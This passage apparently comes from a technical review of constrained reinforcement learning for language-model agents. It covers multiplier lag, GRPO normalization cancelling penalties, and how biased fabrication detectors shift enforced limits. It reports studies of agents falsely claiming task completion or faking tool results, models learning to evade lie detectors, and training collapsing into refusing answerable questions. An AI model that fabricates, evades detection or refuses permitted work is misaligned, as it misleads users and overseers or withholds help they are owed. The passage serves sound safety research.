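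*Saute RL* compares the costs of several methods during training, on a task in which a simulated car drives to a goal past hazards. Ordinary training had an average cost of 19.9 per episode. The trust-region method of Achiam and colleagues and a plain multiplier both lowered it to about 17, and PID control lowered it to 13.7. Costs were very uneven across episodes. Under PID control, one episode in ten had a cost of 48 or more, and one in a hundred had a cost of 83 or more, while the one-in-a-hundred figure for ordinary training was 68. A limit on the average cost permits this unevenness. The paper's own method, which tells the agent how much of its safety budget remains, lowered the average to 0.2 with only slightly less task reward.

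More recent results are better. Yu and colleagues report that their method met its average-cost budget in all six settings they tested. These figures come from different robots, costs and limits, so they are hard to compare and don't give a general failure rate for primal-dual methods.

### When the agent keeps improving

A limit is harder to enforce while an agent's capabilities are being trained, because the multiplier needed keeps changing. Achiam and colleagues saw this with a simulated ant that earned reward for running in a circle but had to stay inside a narrow zone. Under a primal-dual method, the ant roughly kept to its limit until about update 350, when it learned to run. Its violations then spiked, because running required a higher multiplier and the method couldn't raise it fast enough.

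The size of this lag is easy to estimate for the additive rule. If the needed multiplier rises by r per step, λ can keep pace only by also rising by r per step. Each update adds η times the excess, so the rate settles where

excess = r / η.

In the earlier example with 100 requests, the agent's success rate on uncertain requests rose from 60% to 80%, and the multiplier it needed rose from 1.5 to 4. If this change is spread evenly over 1,000 steps, the multiplier has to rise by 0.0025 per step. With η = 0.1, that requires the fabrication rate to exceed the budget by 0.0025 / 0.1 = 0.025, or 2.5 percentage points. An agent with a 5% budget would therefore fabricate in 7.5% of episodes for as long as the improvement continued.

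This idealized calculation assumes that the needed multiplier rises steadily, that the policy responds smoothly enough for the rate to settle, and that the detector is accurate. A sudden new skill, like the ant's running, would cause a spike instead of a constant excess.

As long as λ never reaches zero or a ceiling, the average excess over the run depends only on η, the number of steps, and λ's starting and ending values, because λ's total change equals η times the sum of all the excesses. If λ starts at 1.5 and ends at 4, the measured rate must have averaged 2.5 points over budget across the 1,000 steps, however unevenly. Raising λ from zero to 1.5 requires a total excess equal to that of 300 steps at a rate of 10%. A high starting value avoids this excess but can reduce reward. When Achiam and colleagues started the multiplier at 1,000 in two simple tasks, the agents stayed within their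 limits but in some cases earned much less reward.

A developer has several ways to reduce the lag:

- A larger step size shrinks the excess. With η = 0.5 it would be half a point. With η = 10 it would almost vanish, but a batch of 256 episodes measures a 5% rate with a standard error of about 1.4 points, so chance alone would typically move the multiplier by about 0.14 at every step.
- A stricter target during training allows for the excess. If the program aims for 2.5%, the rate settles at 5% under the same assumptions.
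- A multiplicative rule with η = 0.1 would have an excess of about 1.7 points when the multiplier is 1.5, falling to 0.6 points when it reaches 4.
- Extra training after the agent has stopped improving gives the multiplier time to catch up, which helps the final policy but not the earlier ones.

PID control does not remove a constant excess of this kind. While the excess stays the same, the proportional term adds only a fixed amount to λ, so any continuing rise in λ must come from the running total. The trust-region method recalculates λ at every update, which avoids the accumulated lag but introduces errors in the predicted cost.

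The lag can also keep the fabrication rate below the budget. In the same example, an agent that learned to tell its uncertain requests apart needed a multiplier of 0.25 instead of 1.5. If that change took 1,000 steps, the rate would settle at 3.75%, and the agent would abstain more often than the budget required.

### LACONIC and a limit on length

*LACONIC* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests the additive rule by limiting the average length of a language model's responses, measured in tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes). Length should be easier to control than fabrication, because a program can count tokens exactly and the count shows how far each response is from the budget. A fabrication cost is only 0 or 1 and depends on the detector's judgment.

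The main model, DeepScaleR-1.5B, is a small reasoning model that often writes thousands of tokens to solve a mathematics problem. Liu and colleagues trained it with GRPO for 300 steps and updated the multiplier with

λ ← λ + η × (average length / budget − 1),

keeping λ between zero and a ceiling. The ceiling ensures that a long correct answer still earns more than a short wrong one. It also limits enforcement, and their convergence proof assumes that the budget never requires a multiplier above the ceiling. In the example with 100 requests, a ceiling of 2 would leave the improved agent attempting every uncertain request, with a fabrication rate of 8.5%, because it needs a multiplier of 4 to comply.

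Liu and colleagues also had to change the length penalty. The standard formula, length / budget − 1, rewards the model for shortening a response that is already within the budget. With it, another small model's responses shrank to fewer than ten tokens during training, and its accuracy fell from 40% to 8% before it recovered. They therefore penalized only tokens above the budget when updating the policy. They prove that this change lowers accuracy by at most budget / maximum length. With a budget of 2,000 tokens and a maximum of about 4,000, that allows a loss of 50 percentage points, so the evidence for a small loss comes from the experiments.

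During training, the average length quickly fell below each budget and then stayed close to it. In later tests on four mathematics benchmarks, the average exceeded the budget every time.

| Training | Average test length | Compared with budget | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 5,176 tokens | no budget | 51.1% |
| GRPO without a length penalty | 3,484 tokens | no budget | 48.4% |
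| Budget of 2,000 tokens | 2,462 tokens | 23% over | 50.3% |
| Budget of 1,750 tokens | 2,410 tokens | 38% over | 49.1% |
| Budget of 1,500 tokens | 2,119 tokens | 41% over | 48.3% |
| Budget of 1,000 tokens | 1,643 tokens | 64% over | 47.1% |

Differences between training and testing help explain this. Training cut off every response at about 4,000 tokens, while the tests allowed 32,000. The test average also weights each benchmark equally, including a very difficult one. With the 2,000-token budget, the model averaged 1,556 and 1,869 tokens on two benchmarks, but 2,448 and 3,976 on the others. The constraint applied only to the average over the training problems, where it held.

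At the loosest budget, the model lost only 0.8 points of accuracy compared with the original while writing less than half as much, and it was 1.9 points more accurate than the model that GRPO had trained without a length penalty. Tighter budgets reduced accuracy more, by up to 4.0 points compared with the original. The loss was also larger for the bigger Qwen3-8B. With a 1,000-token budget, it averaged 1,096 tokens in the tests and was 52.2% accurate, compared with 55.0% after ordinary GRPO.

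For the 1,000-token budget, Liu and colleagues also compared the changing multiplier with three fixed ones on DeepScaleR-1.5B. The changing multiplier gave 47.1% accuracy and 1,643 tokens. Fixed weights of 0.001 (46.8% and 3,396 tokens) and 0.01 (45.6% and 2,897 tokens) were worse on both counts. A weight of 0.05 shortened responses slightly more, to 1,528 tokens, but accuracy fell to 41.5%. They tested only three weights, so a value between 0.01 and 0.05 might have done better. The multiplier's step size had little effect. With a 1,500-token budget, step sizes from 0.001 to 0.01 gave average lengths between 2,055 and 2,123 tokens and accuracies within 0.7 points of each other.

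## Why can a 5% limit produce a different rate in language-model training?

In language-model training, an agent with a 5% limit can fabricate in a different share of episodes even when the multiplier is well tuned. GRPO can remove the multiplier from the policy update, so that it no longer affects what the agent learns. The detector that measures fabrication also makes mistakes, so the measured rate can differ from the true one.

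### How GRPO can cancel the multiplier

GRPO turns rewards into advantages by subtracting the group's average and dividing by its standard deviation. Suppose an agent receives a request it cannot fulfil, and abstaining earns 1 while fabricating earns 0. If c is 1 for a fabrication and 0 otherwise, the penalized reward of response i is

r_i = (1 − c_i) − λc_i = 1 − (1 + λ)c_i.

Its distance from the average and the group's standard deviation both contain the factor 1 + λ:

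r_i − mean(r) = −(1 + λ) × (c_i − mean(c)) and std(r) = (1 + λ) × std(c).

Dividing one by the other gives the advantage, which no longer depends on λ:

A_i = −(c_i − mean(c)) / std(c).

For example, suppose one of four responses abstains and three fabricate. With no penalty, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the abstention gets an advantage of 1.73 and each fabrication gets −0.58. With a multiplier of 4, the rewards are 1, −4, −4 and −4, but the advantages are the same.

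If abstaining and fabricating both earn 0 before the penalty, the penalized reward is −λc. The group then has no effect on the agent when the multiplier λ is zero, but the advantages have their full size at any positive λ, however small.

The cancellation is only partial when some responses complete the task. Suppose four of eight responses succeed, three fail honestly and one fabricates. Raising the multiplier λ from 1 to 10 lowers the fabrication's advantage only from −1.98 to −2.62, and no value of λ can lower it below −2.65. The same change lowers the advantage of a success from 0.90 to 0.50 and raises that of an honest failure from −0.54 to 0.21.

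This matters more because one network handles all requests, and training on tasks that reward attempts can raise fabrication elsewhere, as *The Reasoning Trap* showed. A higher multiplier should give more weight to the requests where the agent fabricates, but if the multiplier cancels, that weight stays the same.

In *Safety as a Budget*, Han (2026) observed this while training a small vision-language model, which takes images as well as text. The limit allowed the model to help with at most 10% of harmful requests. Under standard GRPO, the multiplier rose to between 3.2 and 4.7, yet the measured rate stayed between 15% and 21%. On new harmful requests, the model helped 10.2% of the time, compared with 8.9% after training without a limit.

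One remedy is to skip the division by the standard deviation. Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) do this when training agents to stay within budgets of tokens, tool calls or steps, and they note that the division changes the gradient that the Lagrangian prescribes (*Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*). Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch is not a good substitute, because a large multiplier then shrinks the advantages on all the other requests. In a single run by Han using batch-wide division, a limit lowered harmful help only from 8.3% to 7.5%, which could be chance.

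As noted earlier, a penalty has no effect on groups in which every response contains a fabrication, and dropping the division does not change this. These groups still count towards the measured rate, so they raise the multiplier for all other requests. If an agent always fabricates on 4% of requests, it can meet a 5% limit only if it fabricates on no more than about 1% of the rest. If it always fabricates on 6%, no multiplier can bring it within the limit.

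### Normalizing reward and cost separately

Girgis and colleagues keep the division but apply it to the reward and the cost separately, before adding them:

A_i = w_R × (R_i − mean(R)) / std(R) − w_C × (C_i − mean(C)) / std(C).

The weights w_R and w_C sum to 1. When the program normalizes reward and cost separately, doubling w_C relative to w_R doubles the cost's relative influence in every group. If it adds them before normalizing, the effective weight on the normalized cost is w_C × std(C) / std(total), which varies from group to group.

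Separate normalization does not exactly follow the original Lagrangian either. In a group of 16 responses, a lone fabrication has a normalized cost of 3.9, while eight fabrications have a normalized cost of 1 each. Training therefore pushes hardest against fabrications that are rare within their group. If the multiplier settles, the measured rate still equals the limit, but the agent may not reach the best utility attainable at that rate.

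They first compared the two methods on a grid of 100 squares, where an agent had to reach a goal. A fifth of the squares were lava, and the agent's battery drained as it moved. The limits were 1% each for stepping on lava and letting the battery run low. With separate normalization, both rates rose towards their limits. When the program added reward and cost before normalizing, both rates dropped almost to zero early on and stayed there, and results varied more between runs.

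This is probably because a small multiplier acts like a switch. If all attempts in a group reach the goal, they differ only in cost, so even a tiny weight on cost has its full effect. The weights in this method are also never exactly zero, so this effect is always possible. In a test with fixed weights, even the smallest penalty tested, 0.01, made the agent avoid lava almost entirely. The same flaw in GRPO therefore left Han's model above its limit and this agent far below its own.

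### Driving and arithmetic

For a more realistic test, Girgis and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model to plan car journeys. The benchmark scores each plan from 0 to 1 for progress, comfort and similar qualities, but gives 0 if the car causes a collision, leaves the drivable area, drives in the wrong direction or ignores a traffic light. One version trained on this score. The constrained versions trained only on the qualities, with a 1% limit on each of the first three violations.

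| Training | Score, real scenes | Score, synthetic scenes | Stayed in drivable area | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.651 | 0.444 | 78.9% | 0.836 |
| Zero reward for any violation | 0.612 | 0.381 | 80.0% | 0.944 |
| Constrained, reward and cost added first | 0.743 | 0.436 | 88.7% | 0.868 |
| Constrained, normalized separately | 0.774 | 0.516 | 92.8% | 0.796 |
| Constrained PPO | 0.737 | 0.536 | 89.1% | 0.721 |

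The last two columns refer to the real scenes. PPO (proximal policy optimization) is an older method that estimates advantages with a second network, so it avoids GRPO's group normalization but takes more compute to run. It did slightly better than constrained GRPO on the synthetic scenes and slightly worse on the real ones.

Training on the score itself lowered that score from 0.651 to 0.612, because a reward of zero does not show how badly an attempt failed. In a difficult scene where all 16 attempts leave the drivable area, every reward is zero even if half of the attempts also cause a collision, so training cannot favour the attempts that avoid one. In easy scenes, where every attempt obeys the rules, the rewards differ only in qualities such as progress. The model learned to make more progress, but the share of scenes without a collision fell from 95.3% to 89.7%. Measuring violations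 of each rule separately lets training reward a partial improvement.

A reward of zero for every episode with a fabrication would have the same weakness, and would also make an invented answer no worse than an honest failure. Lamb and colleagues compared rewards of zero and −1 for agents that overspent a budget. Only the −1 reward makes failing within the budget preferable to failing outside it, and it generally produced the highest compliance of the eleven objectives they tested.

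None of the constrained drivers met all its limits on the test scenes. Even with separate normalization, the car caused collisions in 4.3% of real scenes and left the drivable area in 7.2%, though the limit for each was 1%. It also made less progress than the starting model, so its higher score came from breaking fewer rules.

The arithmetic experiments trained three sizes of Qwen2.5 on GSM8K. Training rewarded short solutions, with constraints on correctness, formatting and whether the answer was a whole number. Girgis and colleagues report that the limits held on the training problems. On test problems, the share of wrong answers exceeded the limit at every model size.

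| Model size | Limit on wrong answers | Normalized separately | Reward and cost added first | Fixed weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 25% | 28.8% | 36.0% | 37.1% |
| 3 billion | 10% | 19.8% | 24.9% | 23.0% |
| 7 billion | 5% | 11.3% | 26.9% | 23.2% |

Separate normalization came closest to the 5% limit overall of the three methods, but the largest model still got 11.3% of new problems wrong. Constrained PPO did about as well at that size, with 10.9% wrong, and much worse at the smaller sizes. With separate normalization, the largest model also wrote about twice as much as when the program added reward and cost before normalizing, so it gained accuracy but lost some of the reward for brevity.

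### How a biased detector moves the limit

A program can check exactly whether an agent has touched lava, crossed a road edge or given a wrong arithmetic answer, but most fabrications have to be identified by a detector. Any bias in the detector shifts the fabrication rate that the constraint enforces.

Lamb and colleagues show that if the multiplier settles at a value above zero and below its ceiling, the measured rate must equal the limit d. Otherwise the multiplier would still be moving. Han adds a bias b, the average amount by which the measured rate exceeds the true one:

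measured rate = true rate + b

measured rate = d

true rate = d − b.

If the detector's reading is two percentage points too low, a 5% limit gives a true fabrication rate of 7%. Larger errors can keep the multiplier from settling. If the reading is six points too high, meeting the limit would require a true rate of −1%, so the multiplier climbs to its ceiling and the ceiling determines the result. If the reading is four points too low, an agent with a true rate of 8% appears to have a rate of 4%, so the multiplier falls to zero and the constraint switches off.

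A detector can rank responses perfectly and still give a heavily biased estimate of the fabrication rate. Suppose it scores every fabrication 0.3 and every honest response 0.2. GRPO only compares responses within a group, so these scores are good enough for the policy update. But if 5% of responses are fabrications, the average score is 0.205, and the training program would estimate the rate as 20.5%. Researchers usually judge detectors by how well they rank, which doesn't show whether a limit based on their scores will be correct.

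### An experiment with harmful help and refusal

Han tested this with a 2-billion-parameter vision-language model under two limits. The model could help with at most 10% of harmful requests and refuse at most 10% of harmless ones. The detector was an ordinary 4-billion-parameter model that gave the probability that a response was harmful or a refusal. A larger model served as an independent judge.

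The detector estimated an average refusal probability of 18% on harmless requests, while the judge counted 2%. With this 16-point bias, meeting the 10% limit would have required an impossible true refusal rate of −6%. The multiplier on refusal therefore rose throughout training, to between 1.5 and 3.0, although the model hardly ever refused a harmless request. This pressure against refusing also made it harder to teach the model to decline harmful requests.

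Han corrected the scores with a calibration map, which replaces each score with the rate at which the judge found the behaviour among responses with similar scores. The map never reverses the order of two scores. With about 200 labelled responses per question, it reduced the bias to about one point. Han used the corrected scores to set the multiplier and the penalty, but kept the original scores in the basic reward because the map gives many different responses the same score, which leaves GRPO fewer differences to compare.

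The table shows how often the trained models helped with 1,037 new harmful requests, averaged over three runs.

| Method | No limit | Limit with original scores | Limit with calibrated scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | 8.9% | not tested | 10.2% |
| No division by the standard deviation | 13.1% | 11.9% | 6.1% |
| Reward and cost normalized separately | 8.9% | 7.6% | 4.8% |

Both repairs were necessary. Calibration didn't help while standard GRPO cancelled the multiplier, and the limit had little effect with uncalibrated scores. Removing the faulty limit on refusal worked less well than calibrating the scores. Without division by the standard deviation, the rate of harmful help was 9.1% when that limit was removed, compared with 6.1% after calibration. With separate normalization and calibrated scores, the model refused 4% of 100 new harmless requests, up from 1.3% under standard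 GRPO without a limit.

Han also distorted the scores of another detector without changing their order. When the distortion inflated the scores, both multipliers rose to their ceiling of 10 in all three runs. When it deflated them, the multiplier on harm returned to zero in all three, and the model helped with 12.2% of new harmful requests, compared with 7.5% when the scores were undistorted. The formula predicts these outcomes.

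Even after calibration, the final rate differed from the limit. In one calibrated run with a 10% limit, the judge found harmful help in only 3.2% of the last training responses, which suggests that the multiplier was still higher than necessary after 80 steps. With the other detector and a 5% limit, the measured rate was 9% after 80 steps, and the multiplier was still rising.

Calibration also carries over errors in the labels. A person who checked 200 responses found that the judge supplying the labels had caught 72% of the harmful ones, and that 81% of those it called harmful really were. Adjusting for these errors raised the estimated rate of harmful responses for one calibrated model from 7.1% to 8.2%.

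### What detector errors do to a limit on fabrication

A fabrication detector can miss fabrications or flag honest episodes. Suppose it catches a share s of fabrications and wrongly flags a share f of honest episodes. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* gives the resulting relation, which epidemiologists have long used for imperfect medical tests. In its notation-free form, it is

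measured rate = s × true rate + f × (1 − true rate).

If the measured rate settles at the limit d, then

true rate = (d − f) / (s − f).

| Fabrications missed | Honest episodes flagged | True rate under a 5% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 5% |
| 40% | 0% | 8.3% |
| 0% | 4% | 1.0% |
| 40% | 4% | 1.8% |
| 0% | 6% | limit cannot be met |

False alarms matter so much because honest episodes are far more common than fabricated ones. At a true rate of 5%, wrongly flagging 1% of honest episodes adds almost a full point to the measured rate, while missing 1% of fabrications lowers it by only 0.05 points. False alarms matter less when fabrication is common. If the judge that Yin and colleagues used had flagged 4% of honest responses, the true rate behind a measured 90.2% would still have been about 90%.

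Detector errors can also make a constraint appear to reduce correct answers by less than it really does, or by much more. In the earlier example with 100 requests, the best agent within an accurately measured 5% limit answers 51.25 correctly. If the detector misses 40% of fabrications, the best agent answers 56.25 correctly, because it can fabricate more. If the detector instead flags 4% of honest episodes, the best agent can answer only about 20 correctly.

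### How accurate are real detectors?

Published tests suggest that errors of this size are realistic. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, used written rules to detect when agents reported tool results without running any tool. Measured against a language-model judge's labels, the rules caught 66.3% of these cases, and 96.4% of their flags were correct. If a detector caught the same share and raised no false alarms, a 5% limit on the detected rate would allow a true rate of about 7.5%.

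*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examines agents that claimed to have completed a customer's request when the database showed otherwise. A simple classifier based on word patterns caught 51% of these false claims when its threshold flagged 5% of episodes, and 72% of its flags were correct. Those figures imply that about 7% of the episodes contained a false claim. With a looser threshold, the classifier caught 72% of the false claims but flagged 10% of episodes, and half of its flags were wrong. At that threshold, it flagged more than 5% of the episodes in which the agent had succeeded, so even an agent that made no false claims would have exceeded a 5% limit on flags.

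Language-model judges were worse than the classifier at detecting false claims. Advani measured how often a detector gives a false claim a higher suspicion score than a true one, which is 50% for guessing. The classifier scored 83% on new tasks, but none of the five judges exceeded 65% under any instructions. The judges tended to give confident closing messages low suspicion scores. The judges, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are no longer the best models available, so current models may do better.

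A high catch rate can be misleading by itself. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, inserted faults into correct episodes and showed a judge only the user's request and the agent's final reply. Four kinds of fault left the reply unchanged, so the judge saw exactly the same text as in the correct episodes and could not have detected them. It still flagged between 34% and 76% of episodes with these faults. Its catch rate for them was therefore equal to its false-alarm rate, and s − f was zero.

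The difference s − f also determines how much the measured rate changes when the true rate does. In Gurram's experiments, changing one detail in an agent's tool call raised the true error rate by 22 points, but the rate measured by a panel of three judges rose by only 2.5 points. The judges compared answers with a description of the task, not with the correct result. A multiplier based on such a panel would hardly respond to a large increase in errors.

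Some kinds of fabrication are harder to catch than others. *Beyond Final Answers* (2026) compared a judge with human reviewers on 224 agent episodes. The judge and the reviewers agreed on whether a hallucination had occurred in 79% of episodes, but the judge identified only 4 of the 19 logical errors that the reviewers had found. If a detector regularly misses one kind of fabrication, a constraint that relies on that detector gives the agent no reason to avoid that kind.

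### Correcting the measured rate

A developer who knows s and f can correct for them. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends doing this for ordinary model evaluations, with a confidence interval that reflects the uncertainty in both numbers. For a constraint, the simplest method is to change the limit. To hold the true rate at 5%, the measured rate should be

s × 5% + f × 95%.

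If an agent fabricates in 5% of episodes, a detector that misses 40% of fabrications and raises no false alarms flags 3% of episodes. A detector that catches every fabrication but also flags 4% of honest episodes flags 8.8%.

Measuring the false-alarm rate f accurately takes a lot of labelled data. If a detector flags 8 of 200 honest episodes, the estimate of f is 4%, but the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 8%. If f is 2%, a measured fabrication rate of 5% means a true rate of 3.1%. If f is 5% or more, even an agent that never fabricates would reach the limit. Han's remaining bias of one percentage point was small compared with a 10% limit but would be a fifth of a 5% limit.

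The errors can also change as the agent learns. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that using one correction for different models can give misleading comparisons if the judge makes different errors on each. The same problem can arise within a single training run, because the model keeps changing. In Han's experiment, the detector underestimated harmful help by 24 points early in training but by only about 2 points over the whole run. Han therefore fitted the calibration map to responses from throughout an earlier run. Accuracy can also change with the subject matter. Advani's classifiers ranked only 66% to 70% of pairs correctly when they moved between airline and retail tasks without new labels.

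Correcting the average does not correct the individual labels, so the agent is still penalized for honest answers that the detector wrongly flags and not for fabrications that it misses. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) found that training against a detector can even teach a model to avoid detection instead of becoming honest. Developers therefore need to measure the true rate separately.

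### Noise in the measured rate

Even a perfect detector measures the rate only on a sample. With 512 episodes and a true rate of 2%, the standard error is

√(0.02 × 0.98 / 512) = 0.006, or 0.6 percentage points.

The measured rate would therefore usually fall between about 0.8% and 3.2%. This range assumes that the episodes are independent, but GRPO samples several responses to each request. If the 512 episodes consist of eight responses to each of 64 requests, and the agent always behaves the same way on the same request, there are only 64 independent observations and the standard error is almost 1.8 percentage points.

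These errors partly cancel during training because the multiplier adds up many measurements. Averaging ten independent batches would reduce a standard error of 0.6 points to 0.2, but the multiplier would react more slowly to changes in the agent. Han used a moving average, while Lamb and colleagues used only the latest batch so that the measurement described the current agent.

Noise is a greater problem when a developer chooses which version of the agent to release. Suppose 20 versions all have a true fabrication rate of 5%, and the developer tests each on a different set of 512 episodes. The lowest measured rate would typically be about 3.2% by chance. The developer would need to test the chosen version on new episodes to get an unbiased estimate of its rate.

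*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) builds such a test into the training method. The method trains with a stricter limit than the real one, then uses held-out data to calculate an upper confidence bound on the finished model's average cost. If the bound is above the real limit, the method returns no model. With a 5% limit on fabrication and 95% confidence, an agent would pass if it fabricated in at most 39 of 1,000 test episodes.

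This guards against an unlucky sample but not against a biased detector, because training and testing both use the same learned cost model. If a detector misses 40% of fabrications and raises no false alarms, an agent with 39 detected fabrications in 1,000 episodes passes the test even though its estimated true rate is 6.5%.

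## Can an agent meet the limit by refusing to act?

An agent that always abstains never fabricates, so it meets any limit on fabrications per request, but it completes no tasks. The reward for completed tasks should normally steer training away from this policy, because any limit above zero allows another policy that earns more reward. But training changes a policy in small steps, and several experiments have produced models that refuse almost everything, including questions they can answer.

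### Why abstention can be hard to reverse

*Abstention as an Action* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) studies a reward of +1 for a correct answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Under Chow's rule, the best policy answers when its chance of being right is above λ / (1 + λ), which is 82% for λ = 4.5. The paper proves that gradual training can instead lead to a model that answers almost no questions.

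Suppose the model answers a question with probability p, which it calculates from an internal score v using the logistic function, p = σ(v). If an answer is right with probability q, answering earns m = q − λ(1 − q) on average. Training then changes v in proportion to

p(1 − p) × [m − β(v − v_0)],

where v_0 is the original model's score and β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from that model. If m is negative, the reward pushes v down and the model answers less often. The penalty pulls v back towards v_0. Both forces contain the factor p(1 − p), which approaches zero as the model stops answering.

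The push from the reward fades because the model learns about answering only when it answers, which at p = 0.0001 happens once in 10,000 attempts. The pull fades because the usual penalty compares the new model with the original on responses that the new model generates, so answers it almost never gives barely affect the penalty. The table shows both forces for a question that the original model answers 88% of the time, with q = 46%, λ = 4.5 and β = 0.01.

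| Probability of answering | Push towards abstaining | Pull towards the original model |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.49 | 0.005 |
| 1% | 0.02 | 0.0007 |
| 0.01% | 0.0002 | 0.00001 |

The total penalty for never answering is also small. Here it is β × log(1 / 0.12), or about 0.02 points, while each answer loses almost 2 points on average. In an example based on public test results, Che and colleagues calculate that never answering would score worse than the original policy only if β exceeded about 0.12, and typical values are between 0.001 and 0.05. A penalty that compared the models on the original model's responses would not fade in this way, but developers rarely use it.

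### When the collapse happens

Abstaining is the right choice for the question in the table, since 46% is below 82%. Learning to abstain on such questions does harm when it also makes the agent less likely to answer other questions.

Che and colleagues show that this collapse requires three conditions. First, answering everything must lose reward on average, which happens when the average success rate is below λ / (1 + λ). Second, the model must use a shared confidence signal with a limited range to decide whether to answer each question. Third, the model must be able to abstain during training. If any condition fails, the simplified models they analyze do not collapse. For instance, when each question has a separate score v, training ends very close to Chow's rule.

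A developer could easily miss the collapse because the average reward improves throughout. The reward starts below zero, when the model loses points by answering, and rises towards zero as the model stops answering.

Capability training can make the first condition more likely to hold under a constraint. In the earlier example with 100 requests, answering everything loses reward once the multiplier exceeds about 1.9 (65.5 / 34.5). The original agent needs a multiplier of only 1.5. After the agent improves at uncertain requests, the threshold rises to about 2.5, but the multiplier it needs rises to 4.

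### How group normalization changes the threshold

GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which can cancel a multiplier. This division also shifts the threshold for answering when answers are rare. Suppose 15 of 16 responses to a question abstain and one answers. That answer gets an advantage of −3.87 if it is wrong and +3.87 if it is right, whatever the value of λ.

Right and wrong answers therefore carry equal weight, as if λ were 1, and training makes answers more likely whenever the chance of success is above one half. It encourages answering a question with a 60% chance of success, even though the developer's penalty requires 82%. Once the model answers more often, groups contain a mixture of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, so the size of λ matters again and training starts to discourage answering. Che and colleagues calculate that the probability of answering such questions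 settles at a level proportional to 1 / G, where G is the number of responses in a group. How often the model guesses then depends mostly on the group size rather than the penalty.

He and colleagues found the same loss of information in their work on accuracy targets. Most of their groups contained only one or two different rewards. When they kept the division, the model abstained about equally often whether the target was 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9. The model responded to the target, as described earlier, only when they removed the division.

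### Tests on language models

Che and colleagues tested the collapse on Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, using short factual questions. The model had a 15% to 35% chance of success on 80% of the training questions and at least a 90% chance on the other 20%. Its average chance of success was far below the 82% threshold, so answering every question lost reward. The model's first token had to be either a signal to answer or a refusal that ended the response. The researchers did not divide by the standard deviation, so group normalization cannot explain the results.

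The researchers then measured the small model on 500 new questions that it could nearly always answer. In all three runs, the median probability of answering fell from 100% to below 1% within ten training steps, and by step 8,000 it was at most 0.002%. When they forced the model to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time, so it had not lost the knowledge.

Paired runs had no reward signal on the difficult questions but were otherwise identical. In these runs, the median probability of answering the easy questions stayed at 100%. This is strong evidence that, in the original runs, learning to refuse the difficult questions caused the model to stop answering the easy ones.

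The larger model, which was trained only once, already declined about half of the questions it could answer when allowed to abstain. It also collapsed within ten steps and stayed at a median of about 0.01% for about 6,000 steps. It then recovered, and by the end its median was back at 100%, although its average was only 65%. The collapse is therefore not always permanent, but a developer who ran a shorter training run would have missed the recovery.

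These tests deliberately created the conditions for collapse and used only one model family and a fixed choice between answering and refusing. He et al. trained models to abstain without this collapse. They mixed lenient and strict targets and gradually reduced the penalties for the strictest ones, so answering everything may not have lost reward on average. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that moderate rewards for abstaining reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

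### Collapse in ordinary GRPO training

*KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot study that trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO on questions people had typed into a search engine. When correct answers earned 1 and everything else earned 0, the model quickly stopped abstaining. When correct answers earned 1, abstaining 0 and wrong answers −1, its abstention rate rose rapidly and its accuracy fell. With batches of 64, it soon abstained on every question and stopped learning.

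They trace this "abstention trap" to groups that contain only wrong answers and abstentions, the most common kind of group that affects abstention. Abstaining always gets a positive advantage in these groups, so the model learns to abstain before it learns to answer better. Che and colleagues' first condition probably held too, since the threshold was 50% and the original model answered only 38.7% of test questions correctly.

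Gao and colleagues responded with a reward that depends on the whole group of eight responses. If at least one is correct, correct answers earn 1, while wrong answers and abstentions earn −1. If none is correct, abstentions earn 1 and wrong answers earn −1. In the first stage of training, half of the questions use the simple reward for correct answers instead, which gives the model time to improve before it learns to abstain more.

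| Training of the Llama model | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% |
| Reward only for correct answers | 56.3% | 0.0% | 43.7% |
| Rewards of 1, 0 and −1 | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% |

The run with rewards of 1, 0 and −1 in the table did not collapse completely. KARL gave more correct answers than that run, but also more wrong ones. A fairer comparison is to choose randomly between the second and third models in the table, in proportions that give 16.7% wrong answers. This mixture would answer about 38% of questions correctly, roughly four points less than KARL.

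Two further tests show how much the outcome depends on the rewards and questions used early in training. When the whole first stage rewarded only correct answers, the model stopped abstaining and never started again, because the second stage had no abstentions to reinforce. When the training questions were easy enough for the original model to get about 90% right, KARL abstained on only 0.5% of test questions and got 51.0% wrong.

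Search agents can also collapse into refusing almost every question. *To Answer or to Abstain* gave an agent a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.05 for abstaining, so answering had the higher expected reward whenever the chance of being correct was above 5%. An agent trained without any reward for abstaining answered 49.3% of questions correctly, but with the 0.05 reward the agent refused 99.9% of them. Agents that had first learned to search from a stronger model's examples did not collapse. Even with a reward of 0.2 for abstaining, they refused 23.9% of questions and answered 48.8% correctly.

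### Learning confidence first and abstaining later

Che and colleagues propose removing abstention from training. The model must answer every question and report a confidence c between 0 and 1. After training, a separate rule withholds any answer whose confidence is below the chosen threshold.

The reward for the model's confidence c is 1 − (Y − c)², where Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer is right with probability q, training moves c in proportion to 2(q − c), so c stops changing only when it equals q. The model also answers every time, so training always has new evidence about whether its answers are correct.

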